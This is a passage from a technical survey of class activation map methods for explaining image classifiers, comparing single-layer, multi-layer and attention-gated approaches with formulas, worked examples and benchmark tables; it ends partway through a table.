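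To apply this at any layer, Rebuffi and colleagues imagined inserting a 1 by 1 convolution that leaves the activations unchanged. They compared the resulting maps with those calculated for real convolutional layers. The two sets of maps had an average correlation of at least 94% at every layer tested, and their Pointing Game scores differed by about half a percentage point on average.

In the example of the cat and the dog, NormGrad gives 3 × 1 = 3 for the cat and 1 × 1 = 1 for the dog. The dog is dimmer but still visible because NormGrad uses lengths, which have no sign, so evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it. NormGrad's maps also highlighted both animals in a real photograph of a tiger cat and a dog. Rebuffi and colleagues could interpret these maps at the end of each of VGG16's five blocks, while Grad-CAM gave significant maps only at the end of the last two.

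They also derive how the two methods relate when the gradients are the same everywhere:

$$m^{\text{Grad-CAM}}_u = \max\big(\cos(g_u, x_u),\, 0\big) \; m^{\text{NormGrad}}_u$$

The cosine is positive where the activations and gradients point in broadly the same direction. At the last layer of a ResNet, Grad-CAM is therefore NormGrad with a filter that removes locations whose activations lower the class score. Rebuffi and colleagues later added their own filter in Selective NormGrad, which multiplies gradient and activation channel by channel, sets negative products to zero and takes the length of the resulting vector. This gives 3 and 0 in the example. Another remedy is to take one small training step before computing the map. This reduced the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes for nearly all methods, but it requires one more forward and backward pass.

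The table lists each method's VOC score at its best single layer and the width of that layer's grid for a 224-pixel image. The plain gradient here means the largest absolute gradient among the channels at each location.

| Method | ResNet, all images | ResNet, difficult | Cells a side | VGG16, all images | VGG16, difficult | Cells a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.3% | 82.3% | 7 | 86.6% | 74.0% | 14 |
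| Gradient times activation | 90.2% | 81.9% | 7 | 86.4% | 74.5% | 14 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4% | 77.0% | 7 | 86.0% | 72.6% | 14 |
| NormGrad | 84.6% | 72.2% | 14 | 81.9% | 64.8% | 28 |
| Plain gradient | 83.9% | 70.3% | 28 | 86.6% | 66.4% | 14 (all), 28 (difficult) |

Gradient times activation avoids the averaging, but its best layer was also the last, where it scored almost the same as Grad-CAM. NormGrad did best at an earlier layer but scored lower than both. These results support the claim that averaging ruins Grad-CAM at early layers, but they don't show that an early layer is a better choice without the averaging. Rebuffi and colleagues did get higher scores in some cases by combining layers.

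The Pointing Game, however, barely measures the advantage of a fine map. It scores only the brightest point and allows an error of 15 pixels, about half the width of a cell on a 7×7 grid. A map that traced the whole outline of a cat would score no better than a blob in the middle of the cat.

### How LayerCAM and FG-CAM get finer maps

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted maps for tasks that need the exact pixels of an object, for which the last layer's grid is too coarse. Wei and Wang, with others, had a similar complaint: Wei, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, say that earlier CAM-based methods did not take full advantage of shallow features. LayerCAM gives each cell of each channel its own weight, which is the gradient there if it is positive and zero otherwise:

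$$M^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \Big) A^k_{ij} \Big)$$

The cat gets 3 and the dog gets 0. When the activations have passed through a ReLU, no term in the sum is negative, so the outer ReLU has no effect.

LayerCAM differs from gradient times activation because it removes negative gradients before adding up the channels. Suppose a second channel has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5 at the dog's cell. Gradient times activation adds this channel's 0.5 to the first channel's −1, and the total of −0.5 leaves the cell dark in the map for "cat". LayerCAM drops the −1 and gives the cell 0.5. It can therefore highlight a place where the combined evidence counts against the class. This can happen even at the last layer of a ResNet, where CAM includes the channels with negative weights and LayerCAM leaves them out.

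FG-CAM takes a different route to a fine map. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, start at the last convolutional layer and work backwards:

1. They compute channel weights at the last convolutional layer with Grad-CAM or another such method, and multiply each activation map by its weight. They keep the resulting maps separate instead of adding them up.
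2. They pass these values back one layer at a time until they reach the target layer. Each cell divides its value among the cells that fed into it.
3. They add up the channels at the target layer and remove negative values.

The rule for the second step comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a score back to the image without using gradients. If $I_j$ is the value at cell *j* of the later layer, $x_i$ the activation of cell *i* in the earlier one and $w^+_{ij}$ the weight between them, with negative weights set to zero, then cell *i* receives

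$$I_i = \sum_j \frac{w^+_{ij} x_i}{\sum_{i'} w^+_{i'j} x_{i'}} \, I_j$$

For example, a cell with a value of 6 might take input from three cells with activations of 2, 1 and 4 through weights of 1, 1 and −1. The products are 2, 1 and −4. The rule divides the 6 in proportion to the positive products, so the three cells receive 4, 2 and 0, which still total 6. The final step to the image uses a similar rule that allows for negative pixel values.

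FG-CAM takes its information about the class from the last layer and uses the earlier activations only to determine where within a coarse cell the value belongs. If FG-CAM works well, this shows that earlier layers hold useful spatial detail, but gives little evidence of how well they separate classes.

### Scores at three earlier layers

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on a VGG16 with added batch normalisation, which rescales the activations. They targeted the second, third and fourth pooling layers, which have 56, 28 and 14 cells a side. For each of 2,000 ImageNet images, they kept the half of the pixels that the map ranked highest, blurred the rest and recorded the percentage drop in the class's probability. A small average drop suggests that the map picked out the pixels the network needed.

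They also blurred the pixels gradually, starting with the most important, and in a second test restored them to a blurred image in the same order. The overall score is the average probability during restoration minus the average during blurring, so higher is better. The table includes Score-CAM, which masks the image with each activation map and sets that channel's weight from the network's output, so it needs no gradients.

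| Method | Average drop, 14 cells | 28 cells | 56 cells | Overall score, 14 cells | 28 cells | 56 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5% | 72.9% | 83.8% | 0.285 | 0.109 | 0.064 |
| Score-CAM | 32.6% | 51.2% | 57.1% | 0.394 | 0.255 | 0.214 |
| LayerCAM | 24.3% | 27.3% | 30.8% | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.429 |
| FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights | 18.7% | 19.6% | 19.7% | 0.506 | 0.498 | 0.494 |

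At the second pooling layer, Grad-CAM and LayerCAM start from the same activations and gradients. When only the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest were kept, the network's confidence in the class fell by 84% on average, compared with 31% for LayerCAM. This is strong evidence that the early layer contained usable information and that Grad-CAM made poor use of it. But LayerCAM also drops negative gradients, so Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients is not the only difference between the methods.

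Like Grad-CAM, Score-CAM uses one weight per channel, but it computes that weight without gradients. Its average drop of 57% is about halfway between those of the other two methods. Grad-CAM's poor result at this layer may therefore come partly from using a single weight for a whole channel and partly from using the mean gradient as that weight.

LayerCAM still got worse overall as the target layer moved closer to the image. The decline came from the restoration test, where its score fell from 0.566 to 0.513. Its score in the removal test, where lower is better, improved from 0.100 to 0.085. The finest map was the best of the three at finding pixels whose loss hurts the network, but the worst at finding pixels that are enough for the network to recognise the object. Qiu and colleagues' own method hardly changed with depth on either measure in the table.

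The localisation results were similar. On 500 images with one object each, Qiu and colleagues measured what share of the map's total brightness fell inside the object's box. Grad-CAM put 31% to 32% inside the box at the three layers, LayerCAM 48% to 50%, and FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights about 51%. A version of FG-CAM with an extra denoising step reached 65% to 67%. Before passing the values back, this version treats the last layer's maps as one large table, subtracts each channel's mean, splits the result into patterns using singular value decomposition, and keeps only the strongest 10% of them.

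All three target layers come before the last convolutional layer, so the comparison shows which method to use at an early layer, but not whether the resulting map is better than a coarse one from the end of the network.

### Noise in shallow gradients

Qiu and colleagues blame LayerCAM's decline on "shattered" gradients, which become noisier as more layers separate the target from the score. The noise comes from ReLU. If a later layer computes 3 × ReLU(*a* − 1) from an activation *a*, the gradient is 0 when *a* is 0.99 and 3 when *a* is 1.01, although the output has barely changed. A gradient at an early layer passes through many such switches, so two neighbouring cells with nearly equal activations can have very different gradients. Grad-CAM's averaging over locations smooths out some of this noise, but it also removes the differences between the cat and the dog.

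One response is to compute the channel weights without gradients. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses layer-wise relevance propagation instead, and reports that even shallow layers can then provide class-specific information. The method still uses one weight per channel, so if this result holds, some early channels separate classes well enough for a single good weight to work.

Another response is to clean the gradients up. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, used maps from VGG16 to outline objects in VOC images, and scored the overlap between these outlines and the true ones. With ordinary Grad-CAM, the score rose with every block of the network:

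| Block of VGG16 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the true outlines | 10.1% | 10.9% | 11.7% | 14.0% | 25.3% |

Despite these scores, Dong and colleagues saw recognisable detail of the objects in the shallow maps, mixed with noise. They assume that large positive gradients are the most important and the least noisy. Their fix sets every gradient below a threshold to zero before Grad-CAM takes the average:

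$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \; \mathbb{1}\!\left[ \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} > \delta \right]$$

The last factor is 1 if the gradient exceeds the threshold δ and 0 otherwise. At the fifth block, removing only the negative gradients raised the overlap slightly, from 25.3% to 26.2%. The benefit was larger when the shallow blocks were included. The sum of the maps from all five blocks scored 21.6% with all gradients kept, 26.9% with negative gradients removed, and 28.3% with the weakest fifth of the positive gradients also removed. In tests on photographs of surface defects, thresholds up to about the 40th percentile generally helped, and higher ones began to remove the target as well.

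Dong and colleagues conclude that one weight per channel can still draw on shallow layers. However, their fix would not separate the cat from the dog. It would replace the −1 with 0, which raises the mean gradient to 1.5, and both animals would get that same weight. The fix can only help by changing the channels' weights relative to one another. LayerCAM's weights for individual cells have a clear advantage for separating two objects within one channel.

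### Whether finer maps are more faithful

Moving the target earlier doesn't always give a finer grid. The three convolutions in VGG16's fifth block all produce 14×14 maps, and Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, tested their method LIFT-CAM at each of them. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the average drop worsened from 29.2% at the last convolution to 30.2% at the one before and 32.1% at the first. The order was the same on VOC and COCO images. These losses are small, but no gain in resolution offsets them. An earlier target makes most sense when it lies before a pooling layer or another step that shrinks the grid.

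In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) report an example more favourable to earlier layers. They look for the regions of a training image that influenced the network's answer on a test image. To find them, they compare the gradients that the two images produce at a layer, then identify which cells of the training image's activations most affect the similarity. In the example, which used a dog and an 18-layer ResNet, the maps stayed on the dog at the earlier layers but became less focused and spread over more of the image at the last convolutional layer.

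Bacha and George call this consistent with Cogswell and colleagues' results on ResNets. It is hard to see why, since in those results the last stage located the animals and the earlier stages failed. Their maps also measure something different from ordinary attribution maps, and some of the spread may come from stretching a 7-cell grid. One example is limited evidence, but it fits the view that a method without gradient averaging can give sensible maps before the last layer.

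In *Respect the Model*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2024) compare a late and an earlier layer directly, which Qiu and colleagues' tables do not. They ran LayerCAM on 752 ImageNet images, using a late layer with 7 cells a side and an earlier one with 28. Fidelity, their measure of faithfulness, is a correlation between the values in the map and the class score. Moving to the earlier layer raised it from 0.175 to 0.199 on VGG16 and from 0.128 to 0.135 on a 50-layer ResNet. Pointing Game accuracy fell from 86.9% to 86.5% on VGG16, a difference of about three images, and rose from 93.4% to 94.1% on the ResNet, a difference of about five. The earlier layer was at least as good, but the improvement was modest.

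Han and colleagues also tested their own method, SRD, at three resolutions. SRD treats all the channels at a location as one unit, and works out what share of it came from each location in the layer before. Its fidelity went up and then down:

| Cells a side | 7 | 28 | 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on VGG16 | 0.179 | 0.206 | 0.069 |
| Fidelity on ResNet | 0.130 | 0.142 | 0.082 |

SRD's maps at the scale of the image changed least when Han and colleagues added noise to the image, and on the ResNet they had the highest Pointing Game score of all the methods. But despite their sharpness, they were the least faithful of SRD's three maps.

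Qiu and colleagues found no such fall with FG-CAM. At the scale of the image, its average drop was 16.8% with Grad-CAM weights, slightly better than the 19.7% at 56 cells. However, they changed the test a little by sometimes keeping fewer than half the pixels. The two groups also used different methods and measures, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues' tests depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, whereas fidelity also depends on the map's values, so a very fine map may rank the pixels well and still give a poor estimate of how much each one matters.

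## The case for combining layers

Some researchers think no single layer, whether the last or an earlier one, is enough, because class information and spatial detail lie at different depths. They compute a map at each of several layers, resize the maps to match and merge them. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) gives the example of a dermatologist who checks a mole for irregular borders. A coarse map that marks the whole mole doesn't help. A map from a shallow layer has enough resolution, but it is noisy and less specific to the class.

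### Adding and multiplying two small maps

Suppose a cat fills the left half of an image, its tail reaches into the right half, and there is a fence behind it. The deep map *D* has only two cells, 0.8 on the left and 0 on the right, and copying each of them four times stretches it to the grid of the shallow map *S*, which mostly marks edges:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.8 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

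In *S*, the 0.9 and 0.5 in the left column are the cat's outline, the 0 next to the 0.5 is its smooth flank, the 0.6 is the tail, and the 0.9 in the bottom right corner is the fence. Adding and multiplying cell by cell gives

$$D + S = \begin{pmatrix} 1.7 & 0.9 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 1.3 & 0.8 & 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D \odot S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

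Adding the two maps keeps every area that either one marks. The sum shows the whole cat, including the flank, which only the deep map marks, and the tail, which only the shallow map marks. But it also shows the fence, which is brighter than both the flank and the tail. Multiplying the maps keeps only the areas that both mark, which removes the fence and leaves a sharp outline but also removes the flank and the tail.

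In a weighted sum, reducing the shallow map's weight dims the fence but also loses useful detail. With a weight of 0.1, the fence drops to 0.09, but the tail drops to 0.06 and the outline (0.89 and 0.85) hardly stands out from the cells beside it (0.81 and 0.8). Each weight applies to a whole layer, so no choice of weight can make the tail brighter than the fence.

### Plain sums

Combi-CAM, which Faget, Lisani and Colom (2026), in *Combi-CAM*, propose, adds up Grad-CAM maps without weights:

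$$M^c = \sum_{l} U_l\big(M^{c,l}\big)$$

Here $M^{c,l}$ is the Grad-CAM map at layer *l* and $U_l$ stretches it to the size of the image. Faget and his co-authors developed the method for a 32-block network that predicts where a photograph was taken. They add the maps from the end of every block. For an aerial photograph of Paris, the maps marked the Eiffel Tower only from block 22 onwards. Block 22 also had the highest peak, far above that of the last block, so it contributes more to the sum. When the network misidentified a replica of the tower in Madrid as the original, the combined map lay mainly on the tower. For a replica in Las Vegas, which the network placed correctly, the map also covered the surroundings.

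The peaks don't justify Faget and colleagues' conclusion that blocks 22 to 29 contribute more to the decision than the last block does. Block 22 can affect the answer only through the blocks after it, and the size of the values in a Grad-CAM map depends on the scale of the activations and gradients, which differs between layers. Faget and colleagues also compared methods by eye on a handful of photographs, without scores, so the evidence for Combi-CAM is weak.

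FullGrad, a method that Srinivas and Fleuret published in 2019, has a firmer basis. It uses the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. In a network with ReLUs, the class score is exactly the sum of every input times its gradient and every bias times its gradient:

$$y^c = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i} + \sum_n b_n \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial b_n}$$

For example, if *y* = 3 × ReLU(2*x* + 1) and *x* is 2, the score is 15. The gradient for the input is 6, which accounts for 12, and the gradient for the bias is 3, which accounts for the other 3. A convolutional layer applies its biases at every location, so the bias terms of each channel form a map. FullGrad adds these maps over all layers:

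$$M^c = \Psi\Big(x \odot \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x}\Big) + \sum_l \sum_k \Psi\Big(b^{l,k} \odot \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial b^{l,k}}\Big)$$

The function Ψ takes absolute values, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, and upsamples it. These steps destroy the exact total. Evidence against the class counts as much as evidence for it, and a channel that contributed almost nothing gets the same range as one that determined the answer. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, points out that FullGrad also gives too much weight to coarse maps, because networks usually have more channels in their deeper layers. In VGG16, 3,072 of the 4,224 convolutional channels are in the last two blocks and 128 are in the first.

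She proposes using gradient times activation at each layer instead of the bias terms, and summing the channels before applying Ψ, so that each layer counts once. She reports that this gives better maps than FullGrad. She also removed the biases from a 50-layer ResNet and retrained it, so that gradient times activation alone accounted for the whole score. The best maps did not improve. She concludes that a map can be useful without accounting for the whole score.

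### Winsor-CAM's weights

Winsor-CAM gives each layer a weight that depends on the image and the class. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, a paper that the journal IEEE TPAMI accepted in 2026, start with a Grad-CAM map for every convolutional layer. They then score each layer by averaging Grad-CAM's channel weights over its $C_l$ channels and setting negative averages to zero:

$$\Gamma_l = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \frac{1}{C_l} \sum_k \alpha^c_{l,k} \Big)$$

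In an alternative version, the largest channel weight replaces the average. A few layers, often deep ones, can have much higher scores than the rest and would dominate the sum. Winsor-CAM therefore lowers every score above a threshold *T* to *T* itself, a technique that statisticians call Winsorization. The user sets *T* through a percentile *p* of the positive scores. The last step converts the scores to weights and adds up the maps:

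$$w_l = 0.1 + 0.9 \, \frac{\min(\Gamma_l, T) - \Gamma_{\min}}{\Gamma_{\max} - \Gamma_{\min}}, \qquad M^c = \sum_l w_l \, U_l\big(M^{c,l}\big)$$

$\Gamma_{\min}$ and $\Gamma_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest positive scores before clipping, and layers with a score of zero get no weight.

Suppose five layers, from shallow to deep, have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. At *p* = 100 no score is capped, and the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, so the last layer has half of the total weight. At *p* = 50 the threshold is the median, 3, and the weights become 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, which leaves the last layer with a quarter. At *p* = 0 all five weights are 0.1, and the result is a plain average. Lowering *p* thus shifts the emphasis from deep layers to shallow ones. Wall and colleagues consider this control an advantage because a doctor could vary *p* to see both fine texture and larger shapes.

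### Results with and without the correct answer

Wall and colleagues tested the method on photographs from PASCAL VOC that each contained one class of object. They used an automatic threshold to split each map into object and background, then measured the overlap between the map's object region and the object's true outline. They also measured the distance between the map's centre of mass and the object's, as a fraction of the image's diagonal.

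Two other scores, insertion and deletion, can be computed without the outline. Deletion starts from the full image and blurs its pixels in 50 equal steps, beginning with those the map ranks highest, while recording the network's confidence in the class. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average confidence. A low value means the map ranked the pixels the network relied on near the top. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high value is better. Qiu and colleagues used removal and restoration tests of this kind for FG-CAM.

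These are the results for DenseNet121, on images that the network classified correctly:

| Method | Overlap | Distance between centres | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winsor-CAM, best *p* for each image | 46.8% | 0.059 | 0.656 | 0.197 |
| Winsor-CAM, same *p* for all images | 44.1% to 44.5% | 0.064 to 0.066 | 0.636 to 0.643 | 0.208 to 0.215 |
| Plain average of all layers | 42.8% | 0.067 | 0.648 | 0.207 |
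| FullGrad | 43.3% | 0.072 | 0.588 | 0.251 |
| LayerCAM, last layer | 39.2% | 0.069 | 0.615 | 0.247 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 39.0% | 0.074 | 0.623 | 0.242 |

Wall and colleagues' main result, 46.8%, depends on knowing the true outline of the object. For each image they computed maps at eleven values of *p* and kept the best overlap with that outline. They chose *p* separately for each of the four measures, so the numbers in the top row may come from four different maps of the same image. The other methods had one map per image. Taking the best of eleven can only raise a score, even if the differences between the maps are random.

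With one setting for all images, Winsor-CAM's overlap is still about 5 points higher than Grad-CAM's. Most of that lead comes from using more than one layer. Of the full 7.8-point lead, the plain average contributes 3.8 points, the weights at their best fixed setting add 1.7, and choosing *p* for each image adds the remaining 2.3. On insertion and deletion, the plain average was slightly better than every fixed setting.

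Wall and colleagues say that the choice for each image simulates a user who adjusts *p*. But a user normally has no true outline for comparison, and would probably choose the map that best fits the object. That is risky when checking the network. Birchfield's car classifier relied on a white square in the corner, so a user who preferred maps that fell on the car would discard the ones that revealed the problem.

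DenseNet121 also seems a favourable case. Of the six networks Wall and colleagues tested, it was the only one where the plain average had a higher overlap than Grad-CAM at the last layer. On the other five, the average scored 0.4 to 11.8 points lower. On EfficientNet-B0, Winsor-CAM scored slightly below Grad-CAM (39.1% against 39.8%) even with the best *p* for each image. Wall and colleagues report fixed settings on these photographs only for DenseNet121, so it is unclear whether Winsor-CAM would keep its lead on the other networks if *p* were chosen without the correct answer.

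### Adding more shallow layers

Wall and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the sum. DenseNet121 has four dense blocks, which are groups of layers where each layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in the block. The table gives the overlap for the VOC photographs and for PolypGen, a collection of endoscopy images of polyps.

| Layers included | VOC, best *p* per image | VOC, plain average | Polyps, best *p* per image | Polyps, plain average |
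|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolution only (Grad-CAM) | – | 39.0% | – | 31.3% |
| Last dense block | 45.0% | 42.5% | 36.5% | 34.1% |
| Last two blocks | 46.5% | 41.9% | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| Last three blocks | 46.7% | 42.4% | 36.7% | 27.3% |
| All layers | 46.8% | 42.8% | 36.7% | 26.5% |

The plain average hardly supports Wall and colleagues' conclusion from the VOC results that earlier layers improve localisation. Nearly all of its gain appears within the last dense block, where every layer has the same 7 by 7 grid, so finer detail cannot be the reason. A better explanation may be that each convolution in a dense block adds only a few channels to those it receives. The last convolution therefore produces only a small part of the classifier's input, and a map for it alone leaves out most of the evidence. The slow rise in the VOC column with the best *p* is also weak evidence, because adding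 layers lets the eleven maps differ more.

Including shallow layers clearly hurt results on the polyps. The plain average scored 7.6 points lower over the full network than over the last block alone, as critics of summing layers would predict. Dong and colleagues' sum over all five blocks of VGG16 also scored lower than the last block alone, until they removed the negative gradients.

Winsor-CAM's weights helped most here. With all layers and a fixed *p*, its overlap on the polyps was between 32.5% and 34.8%, well above the 26.5% for a plain average of all layers. But its best fixed setting only just beat a plain average of the last block, which reached 34.1%. The weights seem to improve the map more by limiting the influence of the shallow layers than by making use of their information.

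The insertion and deletion scores for the polyps are harder to interpret. Wall and colleagues replaced pixels with black because blurred patches could look like polyps themselves. Grabska-Barwińska describes the problem as a general weakness of such tests. Altering an image anywhere can confuse the network, which makes it hard to tell a good map from a random one.

### Products and RefineCAM

RefineCAM deals with shallow noise by multiplying. Domeniconi and colleagues take the map at a chosen layer *l*, multiply it cell by cell with the maps from all the deeper layers they selected, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

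$$M^c_{\text{refined},\,l} = \prod_{l' \ge l} U_{l'}\big(M^{c,l'}\big)$$

The maps can come from Grad-CAM, LayerCAM or any similar method. Domeniconi and colleagues compare the product of the maps to a logical "and", because a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. Multiplication also increases contrast. If one pixel has a value of 0.8 in each of four maps and another has 0.5 in each, the products are 0.41 and 0.06, so the first pixel becomes about 6.6 times as bright as the second, up from 1.6 times. A very sharp refined map may therefore come from moderate differences that repeat at every layer.

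The main objection is that multiplying maps cannot restore what one layer's map left out, as with the cat's tail. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only refine the maps it receives. Multiplying more layers also makes it more likely that one of them will erase something important.

Domeniconi and colleagues compared the product with two other ways of merging maps, using their own composite score, ARCC. The product scored highest for four of the five attribution methods they tried. One alternative was the geometric mean, the *N*th root of the product of *N* maps. Taking a root doesn't change which of two pixels is brighter, so the pixels have the same brightness order in both merged maps. The product's advantage over the geometric mean must therefore come from its higher contrast, which ARCC partly rewards by giving higher scores to maps with small bright areas. They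 did not test a plain sum, so their comparison doesn't settle whether multiplying is better than adding.

### Best single layer against best combination

Rebuffi and colleagues tested both sums and products. They gave each layer *l* a weight $\gamma_l$, made the weights add up to 1, and merged the maps in one of two ways:

$$M = \sum_l \gamma_l \, M^l \qquad \text{or} \qquad M = \prod_l \big(M^l\big)^{\gamma_l}$$

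In the product, a small exponent reduces how much a low value in one layer suppresses a pixel. A value of 0.1 raised to the power 0.1 becomes 0.79, although a value of 0 still removes the pixel. They tried four sets of weights: equal weights, weights that rise steadily with depth, and weights proportional to each of their two measures of class sensitivity, which are the variation in activations between images and the accuracy of a linear classifier. Using each set in both a sum and a product gives eight combinations. The table compares the best of the eight with the best single layer, by Pointing Game score on VOC.

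| Method | ResNet, all images | ResNet, difficult | VGG16, all images | VGG16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 90.2% → 91.2% | 81.9% → 83.8% | 86.4% → 86.9% | 74.5% → 77.4% |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4% → 88.7% | 77.0% → 79.1% | 86.0% → 86.8% | 72.6% → 74.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3% → 90.5% | 82.3% → 82.6% | 86.6% → 80.6% | 74.0% → 67.8% |
| NormGrad | 84.6% → 83.5% | 72.2% → 70.2% | 81.9% → 81.8% | 64.8% → 64.6% |
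| Plain gradient | 83.9% → 83.3% | 70.3% → 69.4% | 86.6% → 82.7% | 66.4% → 67.4% |

Of the nine methods in the full comparison, only gradient times activation and Selective NormGrad improved in all four settings when layers were combined. Gradient times activation also had the highest score in every column, which is perhaps the best evidence for combining layers. Its largest gain was on difficult images, where the map has to pick out a small object while other classes are present.

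Rebuffi and colleagues chose the best of the eight combinations on the same images they used for scoring, just as they chose the best single layer. This could have exaggerated the gains, but fixing the combination in advance would not have removed them, because the product weighted by classifier accuracy raised the scores of both methods in all four settings, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Other weights worked less well. Those based on the variation between images lowered the score of gradient times activation on VGG16 by up to 7.2 points, probably because this variation decreases in the network's last two layers, which then count for too little. An equal-weight sum also lowered that score slightly.

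Combining layers barely helped Grad-CAM on the ResNet, and on VGG16 even the best of eight combinations scored about 6 points below the last layer alone. Grad-CAM averages gradients, which makes its early maps unreliable, and adding unreliable maps to a good one tends to make it worse. Combi-CAM and Winsor-CAM both combine only Grad-CAM maps. Their results might improve if they used gradient times activation or LayerCAM at the shallow layers, but neither paper reports such a test.

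In Rebuffi and colleagues' example pictures, the combined maps looked sharper than those from single layers, though Pointing Game scores barely reflect fine detail.

### No single head to explain

A map from one layer explains the head after that layer. Maps from two layers explain two different heads, and it is not obvious what their sum or product explains. Grabska-Barwińska's arithmetic makes the difficulty concrete. In a ReLU network, the exact split of the class score works at every layer *l*, if $M^{c,l}$ is the map from gradient times activation and $B^{c,l'}$ is the total of the bias terms at layer *l′*:

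$$y^c = \sum_{i,j} M^{c,l}_{ij} + \sum_{l' > l} B^{c,l'}$$

The map at each layer accounts for the whole score. In the ResNet that she retrained without biases, the score for a picture of a gazelle was 20.2, and the map at every layer added up to 20.2. Adding the maps from two layers gives 40.4, which counts the same evidence twice. A product of maps has no fixed relation to the score. FullGrad's terms, before Ψ changes them, can be added without double counting because each is a separate part of one total.

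This may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know which pixels matter most. Insertion and deletion can test a combined map's ranking of pixels, whatever its values mean. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know where in the network an error arises. Faget and colleagues suggest that Combi-CAM can show when the last block ignores local details that the middle blocks picked up. Their separate maps for each block can show this, but the sum cannot, because a bright spot in it can no longer be traced to a layer.

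## The case for changing the network: attention gates and other designs

The methods so far all take a trained network as it is. Some researchers would rather build a network that keeps fine detail. If a network has shrunk a photograph to a 7 × 7 grid by its last layer, any fine detail in the attribution map must come from somewhere other than that layer.

Yu, Koltun and Funkhouser (2017), in *Dilated Residual Networks*, argue that losing spatial detail also harms the network's predictions. When the labelled object is thin, such as a tripod, the response to the background may overwhelm the response to the object. If shrinking then erases the object's signal, training is unlikely to recover it. Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021), in *F-CAM*, used a simulation to show that a coarse grid limits how well even a perfect map can trace an object. They shrank the true outlines of objects to the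 size of a coarse map and stretched them back by bilinear interpolation, after which the outlines no longer matched the originals.

### How an attention gate works

In an ordinary classifier, the middle layers affect the class score only through the layers after them. Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Gated Networks*, gave two middle layers a direct path to the classifier, with a gate on each path. They started from Sononet, a variant of VGG that recognises standard views in ultrasound scans of fetuses, and attached the gates at its 11th and 14th layers. Each gate works in six steps:

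1. It takes the activations of the middle layer. At location *i* they form a list $x_i$ with one number per channel.
2. It takes a gating signal from the last convolutional layer, where each cell depends on more of the image. Bilinear upsampling stretches this coarser grid to the size of the middle one, which gives a second list, $g_i$, for each location.
3. It multiplies both lists by learned weights, adds the results, sets negative values to zero and combines what remains into one score, $q_i$.
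4. It converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1.
5. It multiplies every channel at location *i* by that location's weight, $\alpha_i$.
6. It sums each channel over all locations, which leaves one number per channel.

The third step is the additive formula:

$$q_i = \psi^\top \, \mathrm{ReLU}\big( W_x^\top x_i + W_g^\top g_i + b \big) + b_\psi$$

The weights $W_x$, $W_g$ and $\psi$ and the constants $b$ and $b_\psi$ are the same at every location and are learned along with the rest of the network. A gate could also multiply the two lists, which is faster. Schlemper and colleagues chose addition because it had worked better in earlier experiments with long lists.

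For the fourth step, their classifier subtracts the lowest score and divides by the total. The last two steps then give the pooled list $\tilde{x}$:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{q_i - q_{\min}}{\sum_j (q_j - q_{\min})}, \qquad \tilde{x} = \sum_i \alpha_i \, x_i$$

They had also tried softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1, but it put nearly all the weight on a few locations and was too sensitive to small changes in brightness. For networks that outline organs, they used a sigmoid, which converts each score separately to a value between 0 and 1.

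A fully connected layer computes the class scores from the pooled lists of both gated layers and a plain average of the last convolutional layer. Training needs only image labels, not outlines or boxes. Schlemper and colleagues got the best results when they first trained each of the three layers to classify on its own and then fitted the fully connected layer to all three lists together.

In the backward pass, a gate also multiplies the gradient through the gated path by $\alpha_i$ and adds a term for the effect of the activations on the gate itself. Training therefore adjusts the earlier filters mostly based on the regions that the gate lets through.

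### One gate on a 2 by 2 grid

Suppose the middle layer has four locations and two channels, and the gating signal has one channel. At each location, the gate adds the two activations to twice the gating signal and subtracts 3. Let $\psi$ be 1 and $b_\psi$ be −2.

| Location | Activations | Gating signal | After ReLU | Score | Weight, normalised | Weight, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3, 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
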